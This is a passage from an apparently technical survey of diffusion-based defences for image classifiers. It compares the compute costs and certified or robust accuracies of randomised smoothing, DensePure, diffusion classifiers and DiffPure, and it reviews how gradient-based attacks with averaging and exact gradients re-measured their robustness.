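| RDC version | Against 1 reverse step | Against 2 | Against 5 | Against 100 |
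|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (1,005 calls) | 1,005 | 503 | 201 | 10 |
| One class per call (10,005 calls) | 10,005 | 5,003 | 2,001 | 100 |

The appendix uses the multi-head count, with which "several hundred" fits a purifier that takes two to five steps. "Thousands" fits the version that scores one class per call, compared with a purifier that takes five steps or fewer. A footnote uses "thousands" for the comparison with DiffPure, which makes sense only for the five-step DiffPure that Li and colleagues ran in their main experiments. RDC needs 10 or 100 times as many calls as the original 100-step DiffPure, depending on the version.

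The ratios are even smaller in seconds. In the RDC paper's timings, the multi-head version took 2.4 times as long as the original DiffPure, and the version with one class per call took 16 times as long. A ratio of one paper's timings to the other's would be unreliable, because Li and colleagues timed 100-step DiffPure at 4.42 seconds on the same model of chip, compared with 0.60 seconds in the RDC paper.

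### Certified diffusion classifiers

In the follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues examine how much of this robustness they can prove. They first show that a diffusion classifier's scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, which guarantees some certified radius. This guarantee is weak, since the radius can't exceed about 0.39 in the ℓ2 norm and averaged 0.0002 with the standard weights. Putting all the weight on heavily noised images raised the average to 0.156.

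Randomised smoothing can certify larger radii, but it classifies noisy copies of an image, and a standard diffusion classifier is designed for clean ones. Two methods adapt the classifier by computing scores for an image that already contains noise. The better of the two, APNDC, makes one model call to estimate the clean image from the noisy copy. It then adds more noise to the copy, denoises it under each class, and measures how far each result is from the first estimate. The copy's vote goes to the class with the smallest total distance.

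This multiplies all three factors of the cost. With 10,000 copies, 100 timesteps and ten classes, certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 10 million calls, and with 1,000 timesteps it takes 100 million. (The paper gives figures ten times higher, which don't match its own settings. Its figure for DensePure, an earlier method that denoises each copy and passes it to an ordinary classifier, seems to be too high by the same factor, so the comparison between them still holds.)

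| Method | Noisy copies | Denoiser calls per image | Certified at ℓ2 0.25 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' one-step denoising | 100,000 | 100,000 | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| DensePure | 100,000 | about 40 million | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| APNDC, 100 timesteps | 10,000 | 10 million | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| APNDC, 1,000 timesteps | 10,000 | 100 million | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

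At a radius of 0.5, the 1,000-timestep version certifies 70.7%. At the smallest radius, APNDC gains about 7 points over one-step denoising with 100 times as many calls, and a further tenfold increase in calls adds another 1.5 points. APNDC uses fewer noisy copies, which makes large radii harder to certify, and does not use the extra training data that the other two methods used.

The 100-timestep version depends on sharing noise between classes. Some random draws of noise are harder to predict than others. In the toy example, a hard draw that added 2.0 to the cat's average alone would change the label to dog. If every class is scored on the same noisy image, the draw adds a similar amount to each average and the gap stays near 1.0. Chen and colleagues found that, with shared noise, eight timesteps were enough to preserve clean accuracy. Their earlier experiments had found no benefit from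 shared noise, but those averaged over all the timesteps, which already removes most of the random variation.

An added procedure for ImageNet, called sift-and-refine, scores all the classes at a few timesteps, discards any class whose error exceeds the lowest by more than a threshold, and uses the rest of the calls on the remaining classes. Easy images take less time because most of their classes are discarded early.

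Even with only 1,000 noisy copies and pictures shrunk to 64×64, certifying one ImageNet image without sift-and-refine would take 100 million calls, or about 35 days on an RTX 3090. Sift-and-refine reduces that to about 28 hours, a 30-fold saving, or about 300-fold if one also counts the cut from 1,000 timesteps to 100. DensePure takes three and a half days. The paper's introduction gives the saving as a factor of 1,000, which these times don't support.

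APNDC certified 46.3% of the ImageNet images at a radius of 0.25 and 38.3% at 0.5. The best competing methods, retested at the same resolution, reached 37.5% and 31.5%. These results aren't comparable with the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues reported at 0.5 on full-size images. Chen and colleagues themselves say the running time makes the method's benefits mainly theoretical.

### Cheaper scoring since 2025

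Discarding classes early also reduces the number of calls when no certificate is needed. In one schedule that Chen and colleagues tried on ImageNet, the classifier scores all 1,000 classes at two timesteps and keeps 500, then scores those at three more timesteps and keeps 80. It scores the 80 at ten more and keeps 40, then uses another 35 to choose the winner. This takes 5,700 calls instead of a million, with 59.18% clean accuracy.

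*BiGain* (2026) also uses shared noise and staged elimination of classes, and it compresses the tokens, the pieces into which the network divides an image. *Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with a noise pattern optimised on a few training images. On ImageNet, its total time, including the optimisation, was about 24% of the time needed to average over five random draws, and accuracy was 3.19 points higher. Many calls per class are still common. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for example, scores every class with multiple noise draws.

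*Advancing Image Classification with Discrete Diffusion Classification Modeling* (2025) reduces computation by applying diffusion to the class label instead of the image. Its method, DiDiCM, needs only 2 or 32 network calls in its efficient settings. At those settings, ordinary classifiers were slightly more accurate on 224×224 images when training data was plentiful. DiDiCM also doesn't measure how well each class explains the image, so RDC's robustness results don't apply to it. The scoring methods that use less compute do measure this, but they would need their own attack tests, since RDC lost robust accuracy with fewer timesteps even when it kept its clean accuracy.

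## Why a guarantee needs thousands of noisy copies

Randomised smoothing certifies an image by classifying many noisy copies of it and taking a vote. A more lopsided vote guarantees that the prediction will hold under larger perturbations, but showing that the vote is lopsided enough takes thousands of copies.

### From a vote to a radius

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) presented the first version of this defence. Its bounds came from differential privacy, a theory about limiting how much a computation's output depends on any one part of its input, and were looser than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tight bound that most later work uses.

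Smoothing starts from any base classifier $f$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ picks most often on such noisy copies. Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ picks this top class. If $p$ is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the label that $g$ gives. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A $p$ of 84% gives a radius of about 1σ, 97.7% gives 2σ and 99.87% gives 3σ. (The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class. Cohen and colleagues bound that by $1-p$ in practice, which leads to this simpler formula.)

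The proof considers the worst case among all classifiers $f$ that give the top class probability $p$ over the noisy copies. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of copies in one direction. This lowers the top class's probability most when the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. The top class then keeps its majority until the perturbation reaches that length and moves the centre of the cloud onto the boundary. For any other classifier with the same $p$, the perturbation needed to remove the majority is at least as long.

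The proof depends on $f$ only through $p$, so $f$ can be a network of any size and can even be random. A defender can therefore put a diffusion model inside $f$ without losing the guarantee.

### Why the radius grows so slowly

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large neural network, so the defence has to estimate it by sampling. The raw share of votes would sometimes overstate $p$, making the certificate false. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then classify $n$ fresh copies and compute a lower confidence bound that exceeds $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.001 and use the bound in place of $p$ in the radius formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

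Even when the vote is unanimous, $p$ may be less than 1. A class with probability $p$ wins all $n$ votes with probability $p^n$, and setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound on $p$ of $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100 copies the bound is 0.933, so the largest certifiable radius is 1.50σ, however good the classifier is. The table also shows the radius when 99% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound, all agree | Radius, all agree | The same at σ = 0.25 | Radius, 99% agree |
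|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 2.29σ |

Going from 100 copies to 100,000 multiplies the computation by a thousand and the largest certifiable radius by about two and a half. Larger radii quickly become impractical. With a unanimous vote, certifying a radius of 3σ takes about 5,100 copies, 4σ about 218,000, and 5σ about 24 million.

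The last column shows that many images gain even less. If the true $p$ is 99%, the radius can't exceed 2.33σ however many copies are used, and increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the radius by less than 4%. The extra copies mostly help on images where the classifier gets almost every noisy copy right.

These limits explain why papers settle on 10,000 copies or more. Suppose a defender uses σ = 0.25 and wants to certify a radius of 0.5, which is 2σ. With 100 copies this is impossible for every image. With 1,000 copies, an image on which 99% of them agree gets a radius of 0.495 and just misses. With 10,000 it gets 0.55. (Some newer methods, such as the analytic one in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), aim for similar certificates with less computation.)

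*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a certified method without random sampling, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more copies. The second claim seems overstated. For a unanimous vote, the number of copies needed for a given radius is proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so cutting the error rate $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies. When 99% of the copies agree, the increase is about 2.4-fold. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy wasn't very sensitive to $\alpha$. Certifying large radii adds far more copies than requiring high confidence does.

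### Predicting a label takes far fewer copies

To give a label without a certificate, the defence only has to find the class that the classifier returns most often. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies $n$ noisy copies and applies a binomial test to the votes for the top two classes. It returns the class with more votes if two equally likely classes would produce a split at least that uneven no more than one time in a thousand, and otherwise abstains. The test needs at least 11 copies, and with exactly 11 they must all agree. With 100 copies, a split of 67 to 33 is enough, but the same split would certify only a negligible radius of about 0.03σ.

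With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 noisy copies, but 110 seconds to certify one from 100,000. The prediction procedure abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions by finding a perturbation that nearly ties the vote without changing the winner.

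Some papers now report the number of copies used for prediction and certification separately. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses 2,000 copies per ImageNet image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it.

An operator could therefore certify a test set once, to learn how robust the smoothed classifier is, and then use tens of copies for everyday predictions. Each new image would still need its own certificate to have a guaranteed radius. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, since it only bounds the distance to the nearest change of label.

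### One denoiser call per copy

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies because they contain far more noise than the photographs it was trained on. At σ = 0.25, the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of about 64 levels out of 255. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues used an ordinary classifier but first cleaned each copy with a diffusion model, a method they call diffusion denoised smoothing.

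The two techniques scale their noise differently. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full contrast, while a diffusion network expects an image that has lost contrast as it gained noise. Multiplying the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ makes them match, provided that

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}$$

The defence finds the level $t$ that satisfies this equation and runs the denoiser from there. For example, a σ of 0.25 on the usual 0 to 1 colour scale is 0.5 on the network's −1 to 1 scale. This gives $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.8$, so the copy keeps 89% of its contrast. On DiffPure's noise schedule, this is $t^* = 0.145$, almost the same as the 0.15 that DiffPure uses on ImageNet. DiffPure would need about 145 denoiser calls from that point, and about 400 for σ = 1.0. Carlini and colleagues make one call in both cases and use the network's first estimate of the clean image.

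A single call also gave better accuracy than the full chain of reverse steps. Carlini and colleagues argue that the network has all the available information about the image at its first call, and that each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of it. The full chain produces sharper pictures but sometimes adds details that belong to another class. A single call produces blurry but mostly faithful pictures, and the classifier handles blur well.

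The problem seems to be the fresh noise more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues got higher accuracy than with a single call when they used a deterministic sampler, which took 18 steps and 35 denoiser calls per image. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, a Wide-ResNet classified 85.0% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 81.3% after one call. At σ = 1.0, the figures were 53.8% and 35.8%. With a larger classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), the gains were only 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points. They report only ordinary accuracy for this sampler, and certifying with it would take 35 times as many calls. In DiffPure, by contrast, removing the fresh noise greatly reduced robust accuracy. A smoothed classifier already gets its randomness from the noisy copies, so its denoiser only has to be accurate.

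Training a network on many noise levels evidently makes it better at removing each of them. Carlini and colleagues trained several simpler denoisers for CIFAR-10, each for just one noise level. At σ = 0.5, the ViT was right on 60.1% of images cleaned by the denoiser trained only for that level, and on 72.3% of those cleaned by a standard diffusion model, which is trained on many levels.

### Certified accuracy and the choice of noise

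Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier method. For each noise level, the table gives their results and the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify.

| σ | Largest possible radius | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
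| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the confidence bound. At σ = 0.25, no image can get a radius of 1.0 from 10,000 copies, even with a unanimous vote. A larger σ raises this limit without extra computation, but noisier copies are harder to classify, and accuracy on unperturbed images drops from 82.8% to 60.0%.

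Papers usually quote the best figure in each column. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) objects that no actual classifier has this combination of results, because a defender would have to know the best σ for each image in advance. A defender who wants to certify radii of 3.0 has to accept 50.0% at a radius of 0.5 instead of the 71.1%.

On CIFAR-10, the ViT certified 76.7% of images at a radius of 0.25 without finetuning, and 79.3% after Carlini and colleagues finetuned it on denoised images. Finetuning adds no computation at inference. It also raised a smaller classifier, a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, from 70.6% to 76.7%, which matches the ViT's score before finetuning.

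Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why such training helps. A single call never estimates the noise perfectly, and the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in that estimate. The classifier therefore receives images that differ from its training data, and the difference grows with σ. They searched for the noise that most misled the classifier after denoising, then trained the classifier on those cases. On ImageNet, this certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 68% after ordinary finetuning and 62% with none, using the same classifier each time. They tested only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of over 4 points, but the improvement appears at all six radii they report.

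### What a certificate costs in time

Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100, so 100,000 noisy copies would take about two minutes. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports a similar speed, about 10 seconds for 10,000 copies on the same type of chip.

Carlini and colleagues' figure of 1.5 seconds for ImageNet is ambiguous, but it must be the time for a whole batch of 32 images, because one reverse step of DiffPure took only 0.11 seconds on an older V100. DiffPure used essentially the same denoiser and processed one image at a time.

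Timings from other groups agree. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports about four minutes per ImageNet image with 10,000 copies on eight RTX 3090s, and *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports about five minutes on eight V100s. If each copy took 1.5 seconds, eight A100s working together would need 31 minutes.

Each copy therefore takes about 0.047 seconds, and certifying one ImageNet picture with 10,000 copies takes just under eight minutes on one A100. Predicting a label from 100 copies would take about five seconds. This requires 100 denoiser calls, as many as DiffPure makes at $t^* = 0.1$, but the copies can run in parallel.

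Smoothing is slow even without a diffusion model. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Cohen and colleagues' method, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. Diffusion denoised smoothing would take about 6,500 hours on A100s for the same images, even with a tenth as many copies.

### DensePure: a second vote inside each copy

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, spend many more denoiser calls on each noisy copy. They show that an ideal reverse process, started from a noisy copy $x_a$, produces a random clean image $x$ with probability density proportional to

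$$p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is now the density of clean images. The likeliest results are images that are both common in the data and close to the copy. One random result can still belong to the wrong class, so DensePure runs the reverse process 40 times from the same copy, classifies all 40 results and takes the majority label. That label then counts as the copy's single vote in the smoothing procedure. Each run has 10 reverse steps, so a copy takes 400 denoiser calls instead of one.

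These repeated runs can't replace noisy copies. Taking a majority vote over the runs from each copy can raise the probability that a copy votes for the top class, while adding copies only brings the confidence bound closer to that probability. Suppose there are two classes, and 60% of the reverse-process runs from a particular copy end in the right one. A majority of 40 runs is then right about 90% of the time. If fewer than half of the runs end in the right class, the majority vote makes the copy less likely to vote for that class than a single run would.

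Extra reverse steps and the inner vote help only when used together. Xiao and colleagues found that more steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without the vote. The drop fits what Carlini and colleagues saw with the full chain. The benefit of more runs levelled off at about 40.

On ImageNet, DensePure certified 77.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 74.0% for one-call denoising in Xiao and colleagues' own rerun. The gain was 7.2 points at a radius of 1.0 and 11.2 points at 2.0. The gains on CIFAR-10 are harder to judge, because the rerun gave one-call denoising lower scores than Carlini and colleagues had reported:

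| CIFAR-10 radius | One call, original test | One call, rerun | DensePure | One call, finetuned ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.7% | 73.8% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 56.2% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 45.3% | 41.6% | 50.4% | 48.7% |
| 1.0 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 37.4% | 35.5% |

At a radius of 0.5, DensePure leads the rerun by 8.4 points but the original result by only 1.6. The original test used all 10,000 test images, while the rerun used 500, which gives the rerun a standard error of about 2.2 points. The two one-call results differ by 6.8 points, about three times that error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Even if the 500 images were unusually hard, the rerun is the fairer comparison because DensePure was tested on the same images.

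Finetuning the classifier did about as well as DensePure with 1/400 as many denoiser calls. It was slightly better at the two smaller radii and slightly worse at the two larger ones. Xiao and colleagues deliberately left their classifier unchanged, so the two approaches could perhaps be combined.

With 10,000 noisy copies, DensePure makes 4 million denoiser calls to certify one ImageNet image, which takes about as many operations as 1.1 billion ResNet-50 passes. At the speed of Carlini and colleagues' A100, that is about 52 hours. Certifying the 500 test images at one noise level would take a single chip almost three years. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies, one image would take about 13 hours.

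In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report a much lower time, 52 minutes, for one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies on an A800, a close relative of the A100. They can't have timed the setting with 400 calls per copy, because those 4 million calls to this denoiser would take eight hours even at the A800's rated peak of 312 trillion operations a second. Perhaps they timed a lighter version, or wrote minutes where they meant hours.

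Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow. They also tried two reverse steps and ten runs per copy, which takes 20 calls instead of 400. With two convolutional classifiers on ImageNet, this faster version still certified more images than one-call denoising at every noise level they tested.

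## What it costs to attack a diffusion defence

A full attack on a diffusion defence takes thousands of times as much computation as a prediction. The first researchers to test these defences used shortcuts, which made DiffPure look about 25 percentage points more robust than it is under a full attack.

### The product for one image

A PGD attack needs a new gradient at every iteration, and computing it means running the whole defence on the current version of the image. The defence adds fresh random noise each time, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable, and the attacker averages over several runs. With $I$ iterations and $m$ runs per iteration, the attack takes

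$$\text{denoiser calls per attacked image} = I \times m \times n \times s$$

where $n$ and $s$ are the noisy copies and the calls per copy from the inference cost formula. Li and colleagues used 200 iterations and 20 runs against the original DiffPure, which has 100 reverse steps on CIFAR-10. That comes to 400,000 denoiser calls for one image, compared with 100 for a prediction.

This figure counts only forward passes. The backward pass that computes the gradient takes about as much computation as the forward pass, and the usual way of saving memory runs every forward step a second time, so the total is closer to the equivalent of 1.2 million forward passes.

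Li and colleagues measured 4.42 seconds for one DiffPure prediction. At that speed, 4,000 predictions in sequence would take almost five hours, not counting backward passes. Processing the averaged runs in parallel shortens this considerably. According to Kassis, Hengartner and Yu's *DiffBreak* (2024), standard attack software performs these runs one at a time. Their software performs them together and stops once the attack succeeds, which made it up to 41 times faster.

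Attacking an ordinary classifier takes far less compute because the classifier is small and, without randomness, needs no averaging. On ImageNet, DiffPure uses 150 reverse steps of the ADM network. A 200-iteration attack on it that averages over 20 runs per iteration takes about 820,000 times as many operations as a 200-iteration attack on ResNet-50 alone. The defence accounts for a factor of about 41,000, and averaging for a factor of 20.

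Defences that make more denoiser calls are even harder to test. The same attack would need about 2.5 million calls per ImageNet image against a single run of Lee and Kim's eight-cycle purifier, and 4 million per CIFAR-10 image against the multi-head diffusion classifier. It needs only 20,000 calls against a purifier with five reverse steps, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable to the computation AutoAttack requires.

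### Why the attacker has to average

Two runs of a diffusion purifier on the same image can produce quite different results. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) compared the directions in which the purifier moved an image under different random noise and found an average correlation of 0.22. When they kept the noise fixed and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. They estimated that the noise affects the output about 170 times as much as an attack-sized change to the image does.

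Attackers average gradients over many noise draws to find a perturbation that works across them, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured its effect in a short, 20-iteration attack. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.04% with one run per iteration and 55.96% with ten. For the guided purifier GDMP, the figures were 53.13% and 40.97%. A test without averaging can therefore overstate robustness by 12 or 13 percentage points.

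### Getting a gradient through 100 steps

To compute a gradient, software normally stores the output of every layer on the way forward and uses it on the way back. DiffPure runs a deep network 100 times in a row, so the stored outputs cover thousands of layers, and memory use grows with the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) tested an earlier implementation that stored every layer's output. It couldn't reach 30 steps with 16 CIFAR-10 images on an RTX A6000.

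Nie and colleagues avoided this in their original tests with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation. The method solves a second equation backwards in time to obtain the gradient, and reconstructs the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver makes small errors at each step, and the result can be poor.

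A surrogate gradient comes from a shorter version of the defence. A purifier can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker computes the gradient using a few large steps and tests the perturbation on the full defence. This uses less memory and computation, but the result is the gradient of a slightly different purifier. Lee and Kim recommend the surrogate when there isn't enough memory to compute the full gradient.

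Checkpointing computes the exact gradient with less memory but more time. The attacker first runs the defence forward and keeps only the image after each step. For CIFAR-10, 100 such images take up little more than a megabyte. The attacker then works backwards from the last step, rerunning each step from its stored image with the same random noise and computing the gradient through that step alone. The memory is freed before moving to the previous step, so it holds only one step's layers at a time. Kang and colleagues used this method for 1,000 steps with almost constant memory.

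The crudest shortcut is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which treats the purifier as if it had left the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues also used this identity approximation for RDC's maximisation steps. Several purifiers were tested only with BPDA in their published results, and Lee and Kim found that this badly overstated their robustness. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients. The robust accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

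### DiffPure under successively better attacks

Li and colleagues collected the results of five evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all at ℓ∞ 8/255, and then tried doubling the effort of their own attack:

| Evaluation | How it computed the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | As if the purifier changed nothing | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Checkpointing, with too few iterations or runs | 53.52% |
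| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Checkpointing, 200 iterations, 20 runs | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 runs | Checkpointing | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 iterations | Checkpointing | 46.16% |

Robust accuracy fell most when researchers stopped using the adjoint method. Chen and colleagues used exact gradients but, in Li and colleagues' view, too few iterations and too few runs to average over. Lee and Kim used enough iterations and runs but only approximate gradients. Li and colleagues combined exact gradients with enough iterations and runs, which lowered accuracy by a further 5 percentage points. Doubling either the iterations or the runs raised the attack to 800,000 denoiser calls per image but changed accuracy by no more than random variation, a little over 1 point.

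The comparison isn't fully controlled. Only the first row and Li and colleagues' own rows have the same clean accuracy, 90.49%, so the other figures probably come from the original papers, with somewhat different set-ups. The later version of Chen and colleagues' paper gives 44.53% for DiffPure, close to Li and colleagues' result.

The original evaluation also differed from the later ones in its choice of attack. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim used plain PGD with averaging. Lee and Kim's results, together with the original one for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 classifier, make it possible to separate the two changes:

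| Attack | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with averaging | 74.38% | 46.84% |

Replacing only the gradients lowers the measured accuracy by 7 points, while only switching from AutoAttack to PGD raises it by 4. Doing both lowers it by 24. PGD is evidently the better attack here, but only when its gradients are good.

Li and colleagues got a similar result with exact gradients. When they attacked DiffPure with five reverse steps, its accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. They suggest that the defence's randomness interferes with AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size. Kassis and colleagues disagree that AutoAttack is weak against purifiers. With their corrected gradient code, AutoAttack did significantly better than earlier attacks, even when they judged each image on a single purification.

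Attacks that avoid gradients cannot replace the full computation. Kang and colleagues tried two attacks that only query the defence and observe its outputs. DiffPure kept about 83% robust accuracy against them, which would make it look stronger than it does in any of the evaluations in Li and colleagues' table.

### Nine other defences that compute at test time

DiffPure's results fit a wider pattern. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run optimisation or another iterative procedure on each input. They compared each defence's inference time with that of its underlying classifier and designed an attack for each defence. All the results are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless the table gives another budget.

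| What the defence does at inference | Cost multiple (time) | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 2 | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Adjusts the image in a single gradient step | 4 | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first guess | 8 | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the image look unperturbed to a detector network | 40 | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
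| Perturbs the image against all classes at once | 46 | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects the classifier's internal activations (2/255) | 59 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Denoises with a score-based model | 176 | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Restores natural image structure, using other images | 407 | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purifies using a self-supervised task | 518 | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

(For the defence that corrects activations, 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction. The original paper had reported 50%.)

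Every defence was less robust than reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robustness. Four others were less robust than the classifier they were meant to protect. Robustness didn't increase with computation. The slowest defence took 518 times as long to run as the classifier and kept 3.7% robustness.

The score-based denoiser is the most similar to DiffPure, and the only one of the nine to add much robustness. It purifies an image ten times and averages the classifier's outputs, which takes 200 calls to its denoising network. Its developers had attacked it using the identity approximation. Croce and colleagues noticed that they could use ordinary gradients instead, because the defence consists entirely of forward passes through networks. They used 10 iterations but averaged over 200 runs, and accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later got 33.48% with 200 iterations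 and 20 runs. The two attacks divided their effort very differently, so their agreement gives some reason to trust the result.

Some of the original tests were weak because of their method rather than a lack of computation. Several developers attacked the classifier without its defence and then tried the resulting images on the defended one. AutoAttack is a poor tool for this because by default it returns the original image whenever it fails. Against a robust classifier, most of the images it returns are therefore clean. For the differential-equation layer, accuracy was 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack and 52.2% on images transferred from an attack that always returns its strongest perturbation. Lee and Kim reduced accuracy further, to 49.28%, by replacing adjoint gradients with direct ones.

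Croce and colleagues recommend trying several types of attack, including gradient-free ones, and checking whether the defence beats its underlying classifier. For randomised defences, they advise averaging over runs or fixing the random seed at each attack step. They note that an inference cost hundreds of times higher greatly increases the effort needed for an accurate test, and question whether such defences are practical.

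### Purpose-built attacks on purifiers

Even exact gradients might be of little use to an attacker if they shrink or grow too much on the way back through thousands of layers. Kang and colleagues added a second objective to their attack, DiffAttack, to address this. At a sample of noise levels, it pushes the partly denoised image away from the noised image at the same level, giving the attack a signal that doesn't have to pass through the whole chain. Under DiffAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.29% to 45.31% with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, and from 70.64% to 46.88% with the smaller WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

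DiffAttack's extra objective may not have contributed much. Li and colleagues reached 45.83% with ordinary PGD and exact gradients, almost the same as DiffAttack's result. Kassis and colleagues report that the additions in DiffAttack and similar methods interfere with the optimisation and weaken the attack.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a different problem, which lies in the averaging itself. Averaging works well if one perturbation can fool most runs of the purifier. But if half of the runs are vulnerable to a change in one direction and half to a change in another, the average gradient points between the two, and following it may fool neither half. They prove that if the best perturbations for two groups of runs are far enough apart, attacking the average does worse than attacking one group alone.

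DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It also reduces the computation in each iteration. For every run, it computes the gradient only from the classifier's output back to the purified image, which takes little computation. It then combines these gradients and backpropagates the result through a single representative run of the purifier. With 20 runs and checkpointing, an iteration would take the equivalent of about 22 forward runs of the purifier instead of 60.

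DiffHammer improved on PGD more in the number of iterations than in attack strength. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 4/255, half the usual perturbation budget, DiffHammer took 26 iterations to reach 90% of the best performance, while PGD took 125. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, about 3 percentage points lower than PGD did.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues report errors in every earlier implementation of checkpointing for purifiers, including DiffHammer's. They also averaged over up to 128 runs on CIFAR-10. When they counted an attack as successful if it worked on any of several purifications, robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%.

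Their explanation is that the attack works on the denoiser as much as on the classifier. The denoiser is an imperfect neural network, and an attacker with exact gradients can find inputs that it turns into images of the wrong class. This contradicts the assumption behind purification that the denoiser always moves an image towards natural ones.

### Known noise and repeated tries

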